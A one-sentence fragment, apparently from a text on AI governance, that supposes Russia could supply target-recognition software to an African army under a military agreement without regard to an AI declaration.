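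Russia could supply target-recognition software to an African army under a military agreement, without reference to the AI declaration.
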